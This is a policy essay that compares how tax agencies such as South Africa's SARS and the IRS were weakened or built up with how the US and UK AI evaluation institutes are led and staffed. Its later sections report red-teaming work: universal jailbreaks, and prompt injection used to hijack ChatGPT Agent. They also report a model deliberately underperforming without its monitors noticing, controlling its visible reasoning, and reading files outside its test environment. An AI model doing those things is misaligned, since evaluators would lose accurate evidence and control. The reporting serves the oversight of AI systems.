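The South African Revenue Service (SARS) was a stronger agency before its decline. The government created it in 1997 from apartheid-era tax and customs offices, and in the year to March 2014 it collected R900 billion. That year a review using the TADAT standards found that SARS followed good international practice on 15 of 27 indicators and was one grade short on another 11, according to the Nugent Commission's *Final Report* (2018). The commission, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Robert Nugent, heard 64 witnesses. Many of the SARS staff who testified said that a "higher purpose", building a democratic country, had kept them there when they could have earned more elsewhere.

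The law gave the SARS commissioner a great deal of power. The finance minister originally appointed the commissioner, but a 2002 amendment gave that choice to the president. After that, only the president could remove a commissioner, and the statute listed no grounds for doing so. The commissioner took all the decisions inside the agency. Nugent later told parliament that the commissioner was "answerable to no one", according to DispatchLIVE's *'Massive failure of governance' at Sars under Tom Moyane, parliament hears* (2019).

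President Jacob Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to head SARS in September 2014. By then Moyane had been talking to the consultancy Bain for almost a year. The Nugent Commission found that the head of Bain's local office, Vittorio Massone, met Moyane at least seven times before bidding for work at SARS. Massone also met Zuma repeatedly, and after one of these meetings, in April 2014, he emailed a colleague that SARS was a "go" after the elections. In June Bain showed Moyane a plan for his first 100 days, which included a slide on identifying people who might hamper change and those "to neutralise". Bain's lawyer gave the commission an innocent explanation of the slide, but the partner who had attended the meeting did not appear before the commission to explain it.

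Within weeks of taking office, Moyane froze the modernisation programme, a decade of work on the agency's computer systems, without consulting Barry Hore, the chief operating officer who ran it. Hore resigned on 1 December. Bain won a contract to diagnose the agency's problems by charging R2.38 million, half its usual rates, and spent about six weeks on the work. SARS then paid Bain about R164 million to restructure the agency, without inviting other bids. An advisory board approved the new structure after a presentation of no more than an hour. The board's chairman admitted that he had not known how SARS was previously organised.

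The new structure grouped staff by profession instead of by the taxpayers they dealt with. The Large Business Centre, which brought in about 30% of revenue, had teams that each knew one industry and handled all of a firm's taxes. Its lawyers now moved to the legal division and its auditors to the audit division. The units that investigated organised crime and the most complex taxpayers were disbanded, and some of their members found out from a chart. Nobody could follow a whole case any more. An order to stop a group of companies moving its assets now needed eight to twelve signatures, up from about four to six. Customs inspections took 2 days in 2013 and 23 days in 2018. Fin24 (2018) reported that SARS moved 200 senior staff without explanation.

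Massone argued that the structure followed best practice abroad and would have worked if the divisions had cooperated. The commission accepted that specialists could be effective when organised that way, but it criticised Bain for deciding on the change before speaking to anyone at SARS and for never asking why the old units existed. Moyane himself insisted on combining personal and company tax in a single division. He later put Jonas Makwakwa, who had attended one of his meetings with Bain before the appointment, in charge of it, which gave Makwakwa operational control of every taxpayer's affairs.

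Tax receipts kept rising in rand, helped by inflation and higher tax rates, but they fell short of what the government had expected. BusinessLIVE's *Sars commissioner should be apolitical, says Nugent* (2018) reports a shortfall of R100 billion since Moyane's arrival, a little over 2% of the roughly R4.4 trillion SARS collected in the four years to March 2018. Slow growth accounts for some of the shortfall. Randall Carolissen, a SARS official who analysed the figures, told the commission that, apart from the economy and changes in tax policy, weaker compliance and a less efficient organisation had also had a large effect.

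Cyril Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in February 2018 and set up the inquiry that May. In its interim report, the Nugent Commission (2018) warned that revenue losses would continue without immediate intervention, and recommended removing Moyane. Ramaphosa dismissed him on 1 November. Moyane went to court and lost, and the Constitutional Court refused him leave to appeal, as reported in Engineering News' *Nugent recommends review of senior Sars staff*. Bain repaid its fees with interest, a total of just under R217 million.

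The State Capture Commission (2022), a wider inquiry into corruption under Zuma, also described a purge of competent officials, compliant appointees, a deliberate weakening of SARS and a climate of fear. Rebuilding was slower. According to SARS, Edward Kieswetter, who became commissioner in May 2019, later told a parliamentary committee that the Large Business Centre was working again after a redesign.

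### Appointments did more harm than budget cuts

Budget cuts played a minor part in these cases. Uganda's authority suffered when its salaries lost value, but Peru's had its own income, and SARS under Moyane spent more than R340 million on contracts with the consultancies Bain and Gartner. A president who wants a weaker tax agency has little reason to cut its budget, since he would lose revenue and might need parliament's consent. He can avoid both problems by appointing a new head, who can reorganise the agency as part of ordinary management.

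The effects last because skilled people leave and the others learn to keep quiet. Early in the Nugent inquiry, some SARS employees were afraid even to be seen at the commission's offices. Information flowed readily only after Moyane had gone, when the inquiry had a month left.

Scholars and judges studied these three cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often agencies decline in this way. They also don't establish whether the agencies were ever independent. Fjeldstad and Mick Moore argued in 2009 that African revenue authorities had rarely been independent of the executive and that this was not always a fault. Modernising a tax agency means taking on powerful people, which is easier for a head who has the president's trust. Estela, Larbi-Siaw and Kagina all had that trust.

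South Africa is a good test of the argument because the president made both a good appointment and a disastrous one under the same amended statute. He appointed Oupa Magashula in 2009, and SARS continued to do well. The disastrous appointment was Moyane's, in 2014. According to the Nugent Commission, the finance minister had run the selection in 2009 but not in 2014. Until 2014, commissioners and finance ministers had worked closely together, although the law did little to require this.

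This supports Fjeldstad and Moore's view that ties to the executive can be useful, and suggests that the useful ties are to people who depend on the revenue. A finance minister who cannot collect taxes has to cut spending or borrow, so he has a reason to defend a competent tax agency, whereas Zuma had other interests. An AI evaluation institute has no obvious equivalent ally, because worse testing doesn't shrink any minister's budget.

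### CAISI in 2026

Between April and November 2026, CAISI went through some of the same things on a much smaller scale. The first was the removal of Collin Burns. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which Burns was still completing his entry formalities when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall. The accounts differ on whether the White House or the department made the decision. In either version, officials above CAISI reversed the choice of director within days, and no statute specified grounds they had to meet.

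In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, an ability CAISI had been testing. Those three bodies would also decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers.

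A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. By the end of the month there were reports that it had to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the two White House officials for technology and cyber policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports had shown companies the security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so ending publication would also deprive the government of a way to steer buyers away from Chinese AI. According to ABC News, broader questions from Congress came in August.

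Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later there was still no permanent director, and the head of NIST was acting in the post.

In the autumn, the centre's lines of command became less clear. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. News came in November, from two former officials, that CAISI's staff had been asked by officials to report informally to a White House office. The two did not want to be named in case current staff suffered for it. Their account does not identify the office, so it may or may not be connected with the new force.

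The year's events at CAISI were far less serious than those at SARS. No one has shown that officials altered a finding, and in July Transformer's sources said that testing and research were continuing as before. Presidents routinely direct executive branch offices, and there are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks would help criminals. But the pressure came in the same way as in the tax cases. Officials changed who led the centre, who did related work, what it could publish and whom its staff answered to, while Congress did not cut its $10 million.

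The opposing view is that closeness to Trump could bring the centre influence and money. The decision in the summer to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable gives this view some support. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to, including his chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary. Fall was not one of them, though he reportedly received a briefing on the technical side. Even excellent evaluations can have no effect if no one senior listens to the evaluator.

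Fjeldstad and Moore's argument also favours closeness to the president, provided that he wants accurate results. Peru's tax agency gained from Fujimori's attention while he needed revenue, but that attention harmed it when he needed to punish critics. The White House would show early signs of valuing CAISI's judgement if it named a permanent director, asked Congress for more money and let the centre publish findings that embarrass an American company. By early November it had not filled the post, and publication was still on hold.

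### AISI and the prime minister

AISI's influence has also depended on personal ties. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so someone who understood the test results could take them straight to the prime minister. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course", but didn't say whether that person would also work at AISI.

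The link survived her move at least for a time, since Andy Burnham was reading AISI's warning to MPs two months later. AISI has also outlasted its first patron, Rishi Sunak. He lost office in July 2024, and the Labour government that followed kept the institute, renamed it and went on funding it. That is better evidence of durability than any promise, but it comes from a period in which every prime minister wanted the institute to exist. CAISI also survived a change of president, with a new name and mandate, and its troubles came later.

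Combining the two jobs created a conflict of interest. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office credits Leung with building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centre construction. An adviser responsible for attracting AI investment has a reason to play down bad news about AI. There is no sign that Leung did so, and AISI continued to find flaws in leading developers' models. But AISI has no rule that would stop a future adviser from holding back a report, and outsiders might never find out.

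### What a founding statute would protect

Supporters of a statute for CAISI include people close to the administration. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. They want Congress to authorise the centre so that its mission survives a future administration with other priorities. But Burns lost the director's job within about three weeks of the brief's publication on 31 March, under the same administration that had given the centre its present mission.

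A statute is good protection against abolition. The tax cases show how much else can go wrong while the agency remains in existence.

| Event | Where it happened | Would a basic statute prevent it? | What might |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government closes the body | None of these cases | Yes, until the law expires or changes | A law without an expiry date |
| The president replaces the head at will | Peru, Uganda in practice, CAISI | No | Listed grounds and a public procedure |
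| A new head breaks up specialist units | SARS | No | Outside approval of major reorganisations |
| Another agency takes over part of the work | CAISI | Only if it assigns the work by name | A defined list of duties |
| Officials stop publication | CAISI | Only if it requires publication | A deadline, with an exception for dangerous details |
| Staff begin to report elsewhere informally | CAISI | No | Regular questioning by legislators |

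The House committee's bill would leave CAISI's director unprotected, and SARS had a permanent statute with the same gap.

The Nugent Commission went further and recommended that the law specify the grounds and procedure for removing a commissioner. An independent panel would interview candidates for the post, and the president would have to publish its advice even if he rejected it. An inspector-general could demand documents and take concerns to the minister, then to the president and parliament. The agency would need the finance minister's approval for its business plan and any change to it. That requirement might have stopped Bain's restructuring, or at least forced Moyane to justify it to someone with an interest in the revenue.

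The commission rejected a supervisory board. It argued that part-time outsiders would not know enough to notice what was going wrong, and cited the advisory board that had accepted the new structure with little scrutiny. In 2017 an earlier South African review, the Davis Tax Committee, had recommended a board with powers to investigate and to draw up the shortlist for commissioner. The advisory board's failure does not show whether a board with those powers would have worked.

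Protecting an agency's head from dismissal can also make it harder to remove a bad one. Ramaphosa could remove Moyane within weeks of the interim report partly because the law set so few conditions. If Zuma had appointed Moyane for a fixed term with strong legal protection, the courts might have kept him in place for much longer. The commission therefore asked for a balance between the agency's autonomy and the power to remove a commissioner who was harming it.

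American law makes some of these remedies harder to adopt. In a 2020 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. The ruling might not cover the director of CAISI, which has no power to punish anyone, but a president could argue that it does. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, as Trump showed by dismissing more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A duty to publish would be easier to defend, because it would govern what the centre does and leave the president free to choose who does it.

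Britain's Parliament has no such constitutional limit and could give AISI's director a fixed term and listed grounds for dismissal. A later Parliament could remove those protections, and might do so without anyone noticing the risk. South Africa moved the power to appoint the tax commissioner from the finance minister to the president while the two offices were cooperating well. Twelve years later, Zuma used that power to appoint Moyane.

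## How did tax administrations learn to examine their most complex taxpayers?

Even an independent agency needs staff who can tell whether a firm's account of its business is true. Tax offices trained people to do this long before governments taxed company profits. One of the best-documented early cases is the British excise, a tax manufacturers paid on goods such as beer, spirits, soap and glass.

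### Barrels, spirits and tobacco

In a 1989 book on the British state's finances, the historian John Brewer described an excise department that had almost 5,000 staff by the 1780s. Recruits learned decimal arithmetic and gauging (measuring how much a vessel holds) from a serving officer, then sat an examination. Officers visited breweries and distilleries on a regular round and recorded their measurements. A supervisor later measured again and compared the figures. The department moved officers around to keep them from becoming too friendly with the traders. Thomas Paine, later a revolutionary writer, lost his excise post in 1765 for recording inspections he had not made.

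Gauging took skill because casks bulge. A standard formula gives the volume as

V = πL(2D² + d²) / 12,

where L is the length of the cask, D its diameter in the middle and d its diameter at the ends. A cask 30 inches long, 26 inches across the middle and 22 inches across the ends holds about 14,420 cubic inches, or 51 of the beer gallons then in use. An officer who misread the middle as 25 inches would get 48 gallons, and nearly 3 gallons would escape tax.

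Brewers could evade tax even when an officer measured their beer accurately. Strong beer was taxed much more heavily than weak "small" beer, so a brewer could make one batch extra strong, wait for the officer to measure it, then mix in small beer and sell it all as strong. To catch this, an officer had to understand brewing well enough to know when to come back.

The tax on spirits depended on their strength. Officers measured this with a hydrometer, a float that sinks deeper in stronger spirit because alcohol is less dense than water. But dissolved sugar makes a spirit denser, so a distiller could sweeten it to get a falsely weak reading. Leading scientists joined the search for a better instrument. The National Archives' *Laboratory of the Government Chemist* includes the minutes of a Royal Society committee that considered new hydrometers in 1803.

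According to an abstract in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a world congress on the history of science, higher taxes under William Pitt the Younger set off a technical contest. By the 1810s some manufacturers were using illicit ingredients in underground works, and some paid "men of science" of their own to dispute the excise's methods. William Ashworth's 2003 history of customs and excise covers the same struggle over measurement.

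In 1842 the excise founded its own laboratory. According to a 1901 magazine article reproduced by Victorian Voices, it had one chemist, George Phillips, and one or two small rooms near the Strand. His task was to detect adulterated tobacco, but other branches of the excise soon wanted his help. He devised ways to work out a beer's original gravity, its density before fermentation, which shows how much sugar the brewer started with. Fermentation turns some of that sugar into alcohol, so a chemist can distil a sample, measure the alcohol and the remaining solids separately, and calculate the original gravity from them. The excise could then check a brewer's statement of the original gravity even if no officer had seen the liquid before it fermented.

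The laboratory's work spread beyond taxes. In 1875 it became the official referee in disputes over food, such as whether a dairy had watered its milk, according to LGC's *Our history*. It took the name Laboratory of the Government Chemist in 1959. Other governments also founded customs laboratories, including France in 1875 and Italy in 1886, according to WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine.

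### One office for the whole firm

Taxes on profits and sales required examiners to check large companies' books, which is much harder than checking a barrel. But a few large firms bring in much of the money, because they pay tax on their own profits and also hand over the value added tax (VAT) on their sales and the income tax they deduct from employees' wages. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of at least 62 countries with a large taxpayer office.

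Before such offices existed, many tax administrations had a separate department for each tax. Suppose a company reports sales of 100 million to the VAT department and 80 million to the profits tax department. Neither department would see anything odd, but an officer with both returns would see the gap of 20 million and could ask about it. The same officer could also compare the wages the company deducts from its profits with the wages on which it withholds tax.

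Large taxpayer offices often organise their staff by industry, because the hard questions differ from one industry to another. Mining examiners need to know how buyers discount low-grade ore, and bank examiners need to know when a bank can reasonably write off a loan. Someone who has examined three mines will notice if the fourth reports an unusual discount. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set up its large-business division in 2000 with five industry groups, but reorganised it in 2016 mainly by region and type of tax issue. South Africa's tax agency lost track of whole cases after it broke up its industry teams, which supports organising by industry. But the agency suffered so much other damage at the same time that it is hard to say how much industry knowledge mattered by itself.

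Firms seem to think large taxpayer offices make a difference. Basri and his co-authors cite a study of Spain, where a company moves to the large taxpayer office once it passes a certain size. Companies cluster just below the threshold, and those just above it report a VAT base about 20% higher than those below.

### Indonesia's medium taxpayer offices

The strongest evidence comes from Indonesia, which already had a national office in Jakarta for its 200 largest taxpayers and extended the idea to the next tier of firms. In 2007, after a trial in six of its 19 tax regions, the government opened medium taxpayer offices in the other 13. Each took over roughly the 330 largest companies in its region, about 4% of the total.

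The government reorganised the ordinary offices at the same time, so both kinds of office had the same structure, computer systems and procedures. Each taxpayer dealt with a single office for all its taxes and had an account representative, an official who answered the firm's questions, studied its returns and called it in to explain anything strange. The two kinds of office differed mainly in how many firms each official had to watch.

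| | Medium taxpayer office | Ordinary office |
|---|---|---|
| Companies per account representative | 17–26 | 56–125 |
| Companies per auditor | 17–26 | 56–125 |
| Individual taxpayers as well | None | Hundreds, often thousands |
| Average experience of account representatives | 8.3 years | 7.9 years |

Basri and colleagues measured how much more tax payments grew among the transferred firms than among similar firms in ordinary offices. Because the government had picked the largest firms to transfer, a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore gave more weight to ordinary-office firms that resembled the transferred ones, until the two groups had the same average revenue and tax payments in 2005, the last year before the reform could have had any effect. They could not compare firms just above and below a cut-off, because officials had not kept the spreadsheets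 they used to choose firms. They matched the groups only on 2005, but the two had followed similar trends since 2003, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

The transferred firms paid an average of 520 million rupiah (about $52,000) more tax a year than they would have otherwise, an increase of 127%. VAT rose by 133% and corporate income tax by 118%. Closer supervision cost about 8 million rupiah per firm a year, so each extra rupiah spent brought in a net 64. Payments by firms that were not transferred stayed roughly flat, so a drop in their payments does not explain the gain.

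How much would Indonesia have had to raise tax rates to get the same money? Taking only the extra corporate income tax, the top rate on all companies would have had to go from 30% to 38%. If companies did not react to tax rates, 5 points would have been enough. But Basri and colleagues estimate that reported profit falls by about 0.58% for each 1% fall in the share of profit a company keeps. At a tax rate t, a small increase therefore brings in only

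1 − 0.58 × t / (1 − t)

of what it would if profits stayed the same. That is 75% at a rate of 30% and about 65% at 38%, so the government has to raise the rate further to make up for the loss.

Companies apparently began to declare whole parts of their business that they had been hiding. Reported sales rose by 75% and reported costs by about the same. Profit margins therefore did not change, so the officials did not get these results mainly by disallowing deductions. Companies also corrected returns from before the transfer but made fewer corrections to later ones, which suggests that the later returns were more accurate from the start.

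The gain roughly doubled between 2007 and 2011, although staffing stayed about the same. One explanation, suggested by Basri and colleagues, is that firms in a medium office have less reason to stay small or hide their growth. Overstretched officials in an ordinary office concentrate on the biggest firms, so a company that grows attracts more scrutiny, whereas scrutiny in a medium office depends much less on size. Officials may also have got to know their firms better over the years, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

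This is good evidence for giving a few important firms more attention, but weaker evidence for the value of expertise, because the officials in the new offices were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar performance scores. The study also leaves out the 200 largest taxpayers, whose identities would have been too easy to guess. Basri and colleagues think the effect might be smaller for them, because they were probably under close scrutiny already. A multinational that moves profits abroad through lawful-looking contracts poses a different problem from a regional manufacturer that leaves sales off its books.

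### How a transfer pricing audit works

Transfer prices are the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Under the arm's length principle, which most countries follow, these companies must use the prices that unrelated firms would have agreed on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes guidelines on how to work out these prices, and the current edition has more than 600 pages.

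Suppose a foreign phone maker sells through its own local distributor. The distributor earns an operating profit of 1 million on sales of 100 million, a margin of 1%. The auditor suspects that the phone maker charges the distributor too much for the phones, which would move profit out of the country.

The audit begins with a functional analysis, an account of what each company does, what it owns and what risks it takes. A checklist helps auditors collect the contracts, accounts and organisation charts they always need, but experience matters when these documents don't match what people do. A contract might assign the risk of unsold phones to the foreign parent, which would justify giving the parent a larger share of the profit, while local managers decide how many phones to order and the local company bears the loss when they order too many. An auditor who has seen this before will interview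 the warehouse manager as well as the tax director.

Next the auditor looks for independent distributors to compare with this one. Software can search a database of company accounts by industry and size. Suppose it finds seven firms with margins of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9%. The median is 4%, so the auditor proposes raising the distributor's profit from 1 million to 4 million. At a tax rate of 25%, the distributor would owe another 750,000.

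The company replies that the two most profitable firms own valuable brands and so are not comparable. Without them, the median falls to 3% and the extra tax to 500,000. A third of the bill therefore depends on whether those two firms are comparable. No rule determines this, so auditors have to use their judgement, which they develop by having earlier judgements challenged.

If the two sides cannot agree, the company can appeal and then go to court, so the tax office has to decide which points it could defend before a judge and which it should trade away. The parent company's country may also have to get involved, because the group pays tax twice on the same profit unless that country refunds some of what it collected from the parent. Manuals set out the procedure, but officials learn to negotiate by working on real cases beside someone who has done it before. Tax Inspectors Without Borders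 therefore sends experienced auditors to work with tax offices in poorer countries.

### The IRS against Microsoft

Real cases can involve tens of billions of dollars. ProPublica's *The IRS Decided to Get Tough Against Microsoft. Microsoft Got Tougher* reconstructs one from court papers, public records and interviews. In 2005 Microsoft sold rights to its software to a subsidiary in Puerto Rico, where a factory with about 85 employees copied Windows and Office onto CDs. The rights entitled the subsidiary to a share of Microsoft's profits in the Americas. The IRS calculated that the subsidiary would pay its parent about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion. Puerto Rico had agreed to tax the $39 billion difference at close to zero, while the US rate was 35%.

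The IRS began auditing Microsoft in 2007 and sent the company its findings in May 2011. A week later Samuel Maruca arrived to run a new transfer pricing unit, after decades as a tax lawyer advising companies on such audits. His unit had about 60 agents, lawyers and economists, half of them from outside the IRS. Maruca and his colleague Eli Hoory thought the first team, which had only one outside expert, had accepted too many of Microsoft's figures. In early 2012 the IRS withdrew the findings and started again.

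Hoory's team found things that the first audit had apparently missed or not pursued. Microsoft had told investors to expect revenue growth of 10 to 12%, but used 4% to set the price of the rights. Over ten years, revenue grows by 48% at 4% a year and almost triples at 11%, so the lower forecast made the rights look much less valuable. The team also found a consultant's report that valued the Puerto Rican company at $30.4 billion just after the deal, though it had been worth almost nothing the day before. Seeing that these figures clashed took no advanced mathematics, but someone had to think of looking for them among tens of thousands of pages and know what they meant.

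Hoory presented his findings in January 2014. Microsoft declined to discuss a settlement and asked the IRS to finish the audit so that it could go to the agency's appeals office. The IRS's inspector general found that appeals reduced the tax claimed in transfer pricing audits by an average of 81%, so Microsoft had good reason to want one. The IRS considered sending the case straight to court. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel for $2.2 million and used a rare kind of summons that suspended the legal time limit on the audit.

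Microsoft fought the summons and lost, but the dispute took years. Business groups whose members included Microsoft lobbied against Hoory's methods, arguing that they destroyed cooperation between firms and the IRS. In 2019 Congress restricted those methods and barred the agency from using outside lawyers to question witnesses under oath. Budget cuts had also shrunk the IRS's enforcement staff by more than a third since 2010. The agency audited nearly every company with assets above $20 billion in 2010, but fewer than half by 2018.

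In September 2023 the IRS proposed that Microsoft pay an additional $28.9 billion in tax, plus penalties and interest, for the years 2004 to 2013. In its accounts for March 2026, Microsoft still planned to contest this before the appeals office and, if necessary, in court. The IRS was also still auditing the years 2014 to 2017.

Microsoft denies owing the money and may yet win. Andrew Silverman, an analyst quoted in Bloomberg Government's *IRS’s $28.9 Billion Tax Claim Against Microsoft, Explained*, said that the IRS keeps losing such cases because it is hard to claim to know the value of intellectual property better than the company that created it. Delay could cost Microsoft money too, because interest builds up on any tax it turns out to owe. But the company could hire lawyers for as long as the case lasted, while the IRS lost staff and some of the powers it had used. Maruca's unit had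 the expertise to build a much stronger case, but that did not end the dispute.

### AISI's caseload

An AI evaluation institute has even fewer firms to examine than a large taxpayer office. Basri and colleagues cite figures showing that large taxpayer offices in upper-middle-income countries have about eight companies per staff member. If AISI's technical staff of more than 100 concentrated on six leading developers, each developer would have more than 16 people examining it. With so few firms to cover, an AI evaluation institute should gain more from knowing each developer's systems deeply than from being able to process many developers quickly.

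The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Maruca's unit also recruited from the side it had to examine.

AISI has turned some of its knowledge into software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them (including any tools it can use), and a way to score the results. Inspect then runs the test the same way on any model and keeps a full record. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, later moved its tests to Inspect. Like the database search in a transfer pricing audit, the software saves examiners from rebuilding the routine part every time. They still have to choose the tasks and decide whether a low score reflects the model or a bad set-up.

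The other part of AISI's work, attacking a model's safeguards, depends more on practice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a campaign that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request, in this case about biological weapons. They tried to break a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tried again, with the two teams meeting about once a week.

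AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. AISI also found settings that let harmful material in or out without the moderation system detecting it. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

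CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent in the same summer. Its staff first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the material it reads, and about half of their attacks succeeded. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack required knowledge of both conventional computer security and AI agents, and CAISI's team included experts in each.

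Later findings came faster. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, AISI got around the launch safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model within a few hours for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to longer agentic tasks. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, spent five days getting an Anthropic model with an earlier version of those safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The two attempts had different targets, so they don't show which team was better.

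These cases suggest that a few experts who work closely with a developer can find serious problems. They do not show how much of the success was due to expertise, because AISI also had exceptional access. OpenAI gave its testers unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. OpenAI says that outsiders without this access would have had a much harder time reaching some of the failures. The evidence also comes largely from the developers, who choose what to include in their posts and system cards.

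The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also compare developers, as an industry team in a tax office compares mines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so calling a model "vulnerable" does little to distinguish it from others. The time an expert needs to break in is more informative, and AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. But that time also depends on the expert's skill. If AISI replaced its best attackers with beginners, the next model would look safer than it was. A written method cannot fully prevent that, so the institute has to keep experienced people and check new testers against them.

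### How long an examiner's knowledge lasts

Hoory could use documents from 2005 in an audit nine years later because the legal question had not changed. AI evaluators cannot count on their tests staying useful for that long. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in spring 2026 that no model had yet completed AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced a model that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test that every model failed in spring could therefore be useful for only a few months.

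Recent models passed some of OpenAI's tests of resistance to prompt injection so easily that OpenAI has already retired them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on a newer test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model.

More seriously, models may affect the evidence itself. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. It was also better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that evaluators read for signs of trouble. OpenAI found this under artificial conditions and reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than the earlier model. Still, evaluators who rely on a model's reasoning now have to check it by other means, just as the excise could not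 rely on a hydrometer once distillers added sugar.

The rapid change reduces the value of old tests more than the value of experienced staff. Someone who has attacked ten systems has a better idea of where the eleventh may be weak, even if none of the old attacks work. Tax specialists can take years to learn their trade and then use it for decades, but AI evaluators soon fall behind if they stop working with new models, so an institute that loses access to those models also starts to lose skill. In September 2026, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

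Microsoft had more to gain from a slow examination, but an AI developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can release its model before the examiners finish. An institute therefore needs to recruit people early enough that they already know the developer's systems when a new model arrives.

### The case for outside evaluators

If methods change every few months, a government might do better to hire private evaluators as needed. These firms can pay market salaries and can specialise in a narrow kind of attack that a public institute needs to test for only occasionally. Developers already use them. For example, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, to test GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection.

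However, an evaluator that works for the developer reports to the developer. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The company deserves some credit for publishing this, but readers of the card have only Anthropic's word for how serious the incident was.

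A government can avoid this by hiring the evaluator itself, but it then needs someone who can judge the work. The advisory board of South Africa's tax agency could not judge Bain's restructuring of the agency. The IRS used outsiders more sensibly when it hired Quinn Emanuel, because Hoory knew the case and, as the judge found, the firm worked under the agency's direct supervision. The IRS's earlier audit of Microsoft, with one outside economist and a team that trusted the company's numbers, had been much weaker.

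Britain privatised its old excise laboratory in 1996. The company, LGC, still hosts the Government Chemist, who helps to settle disputes about food. This arrangement is reasonable because chemists largely agree on how to test milk for added water, and another laboratory can repeat a disputed test. Governments could buy AI evaluations in the same way if evaluators agreed as widely on their methods. Until then, governments need their own staff who can choose the tests and recognise a bad result.

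## Does better pay keep specialists and make them effective?

People who can choose a good test and recognise a bad result can usually earn more outside government. Many tax reforms therefore began with a large pay rise. Reformers hoped that good candidates would apply, trained staff would stay, everyone would work harder, and fewer officials would take bribes. A pay rise can achieve one of these without the others. An agency may get hundreds of applications for every post and still lose its best auditors after three years. Or it may keep nearly all its staff because no other job gives them as many chances to take bribes.

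### Uganda and Tanzania

When the Uganda Revenue Authority opened in 1991, its staff earned on average eight to nine times as much as civil servants in equivalent posts, according to Fjeldstad's *Revenue administration and corruption* (2005). Fjeldstad and Moore's *Revenue Authorities and State Capacity in Anglophone Africa* (2008) explains that it could pay this much because the new African revenue authorities had some freedom from civil service rules on recruitment and pay. Tanzania's authority, which opened in 1996, also paid well above civil service rates. It rehired only about two thirds of the old tax staff and left out people the new managers considered corrupt.

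Revenue rose in both countries at first. But the gains were hard to sustain and corruption seemed to increase, according to the Chr. Michelsen Institute's *Tax evasion and corruption in developing countries*, which summarizes a research project that began in 2002. In a 1998 survey of 243 Ugandan firms, 43% said they paid bribes to tax officers at least occasionally. Medium-sized firms bore the heaviest burden, paying 3.5% of their sales in bribes. A single survey cannot show whether bribery was worse before 1991, but it was still common while tax officers still earned several times as much as other civil servants.

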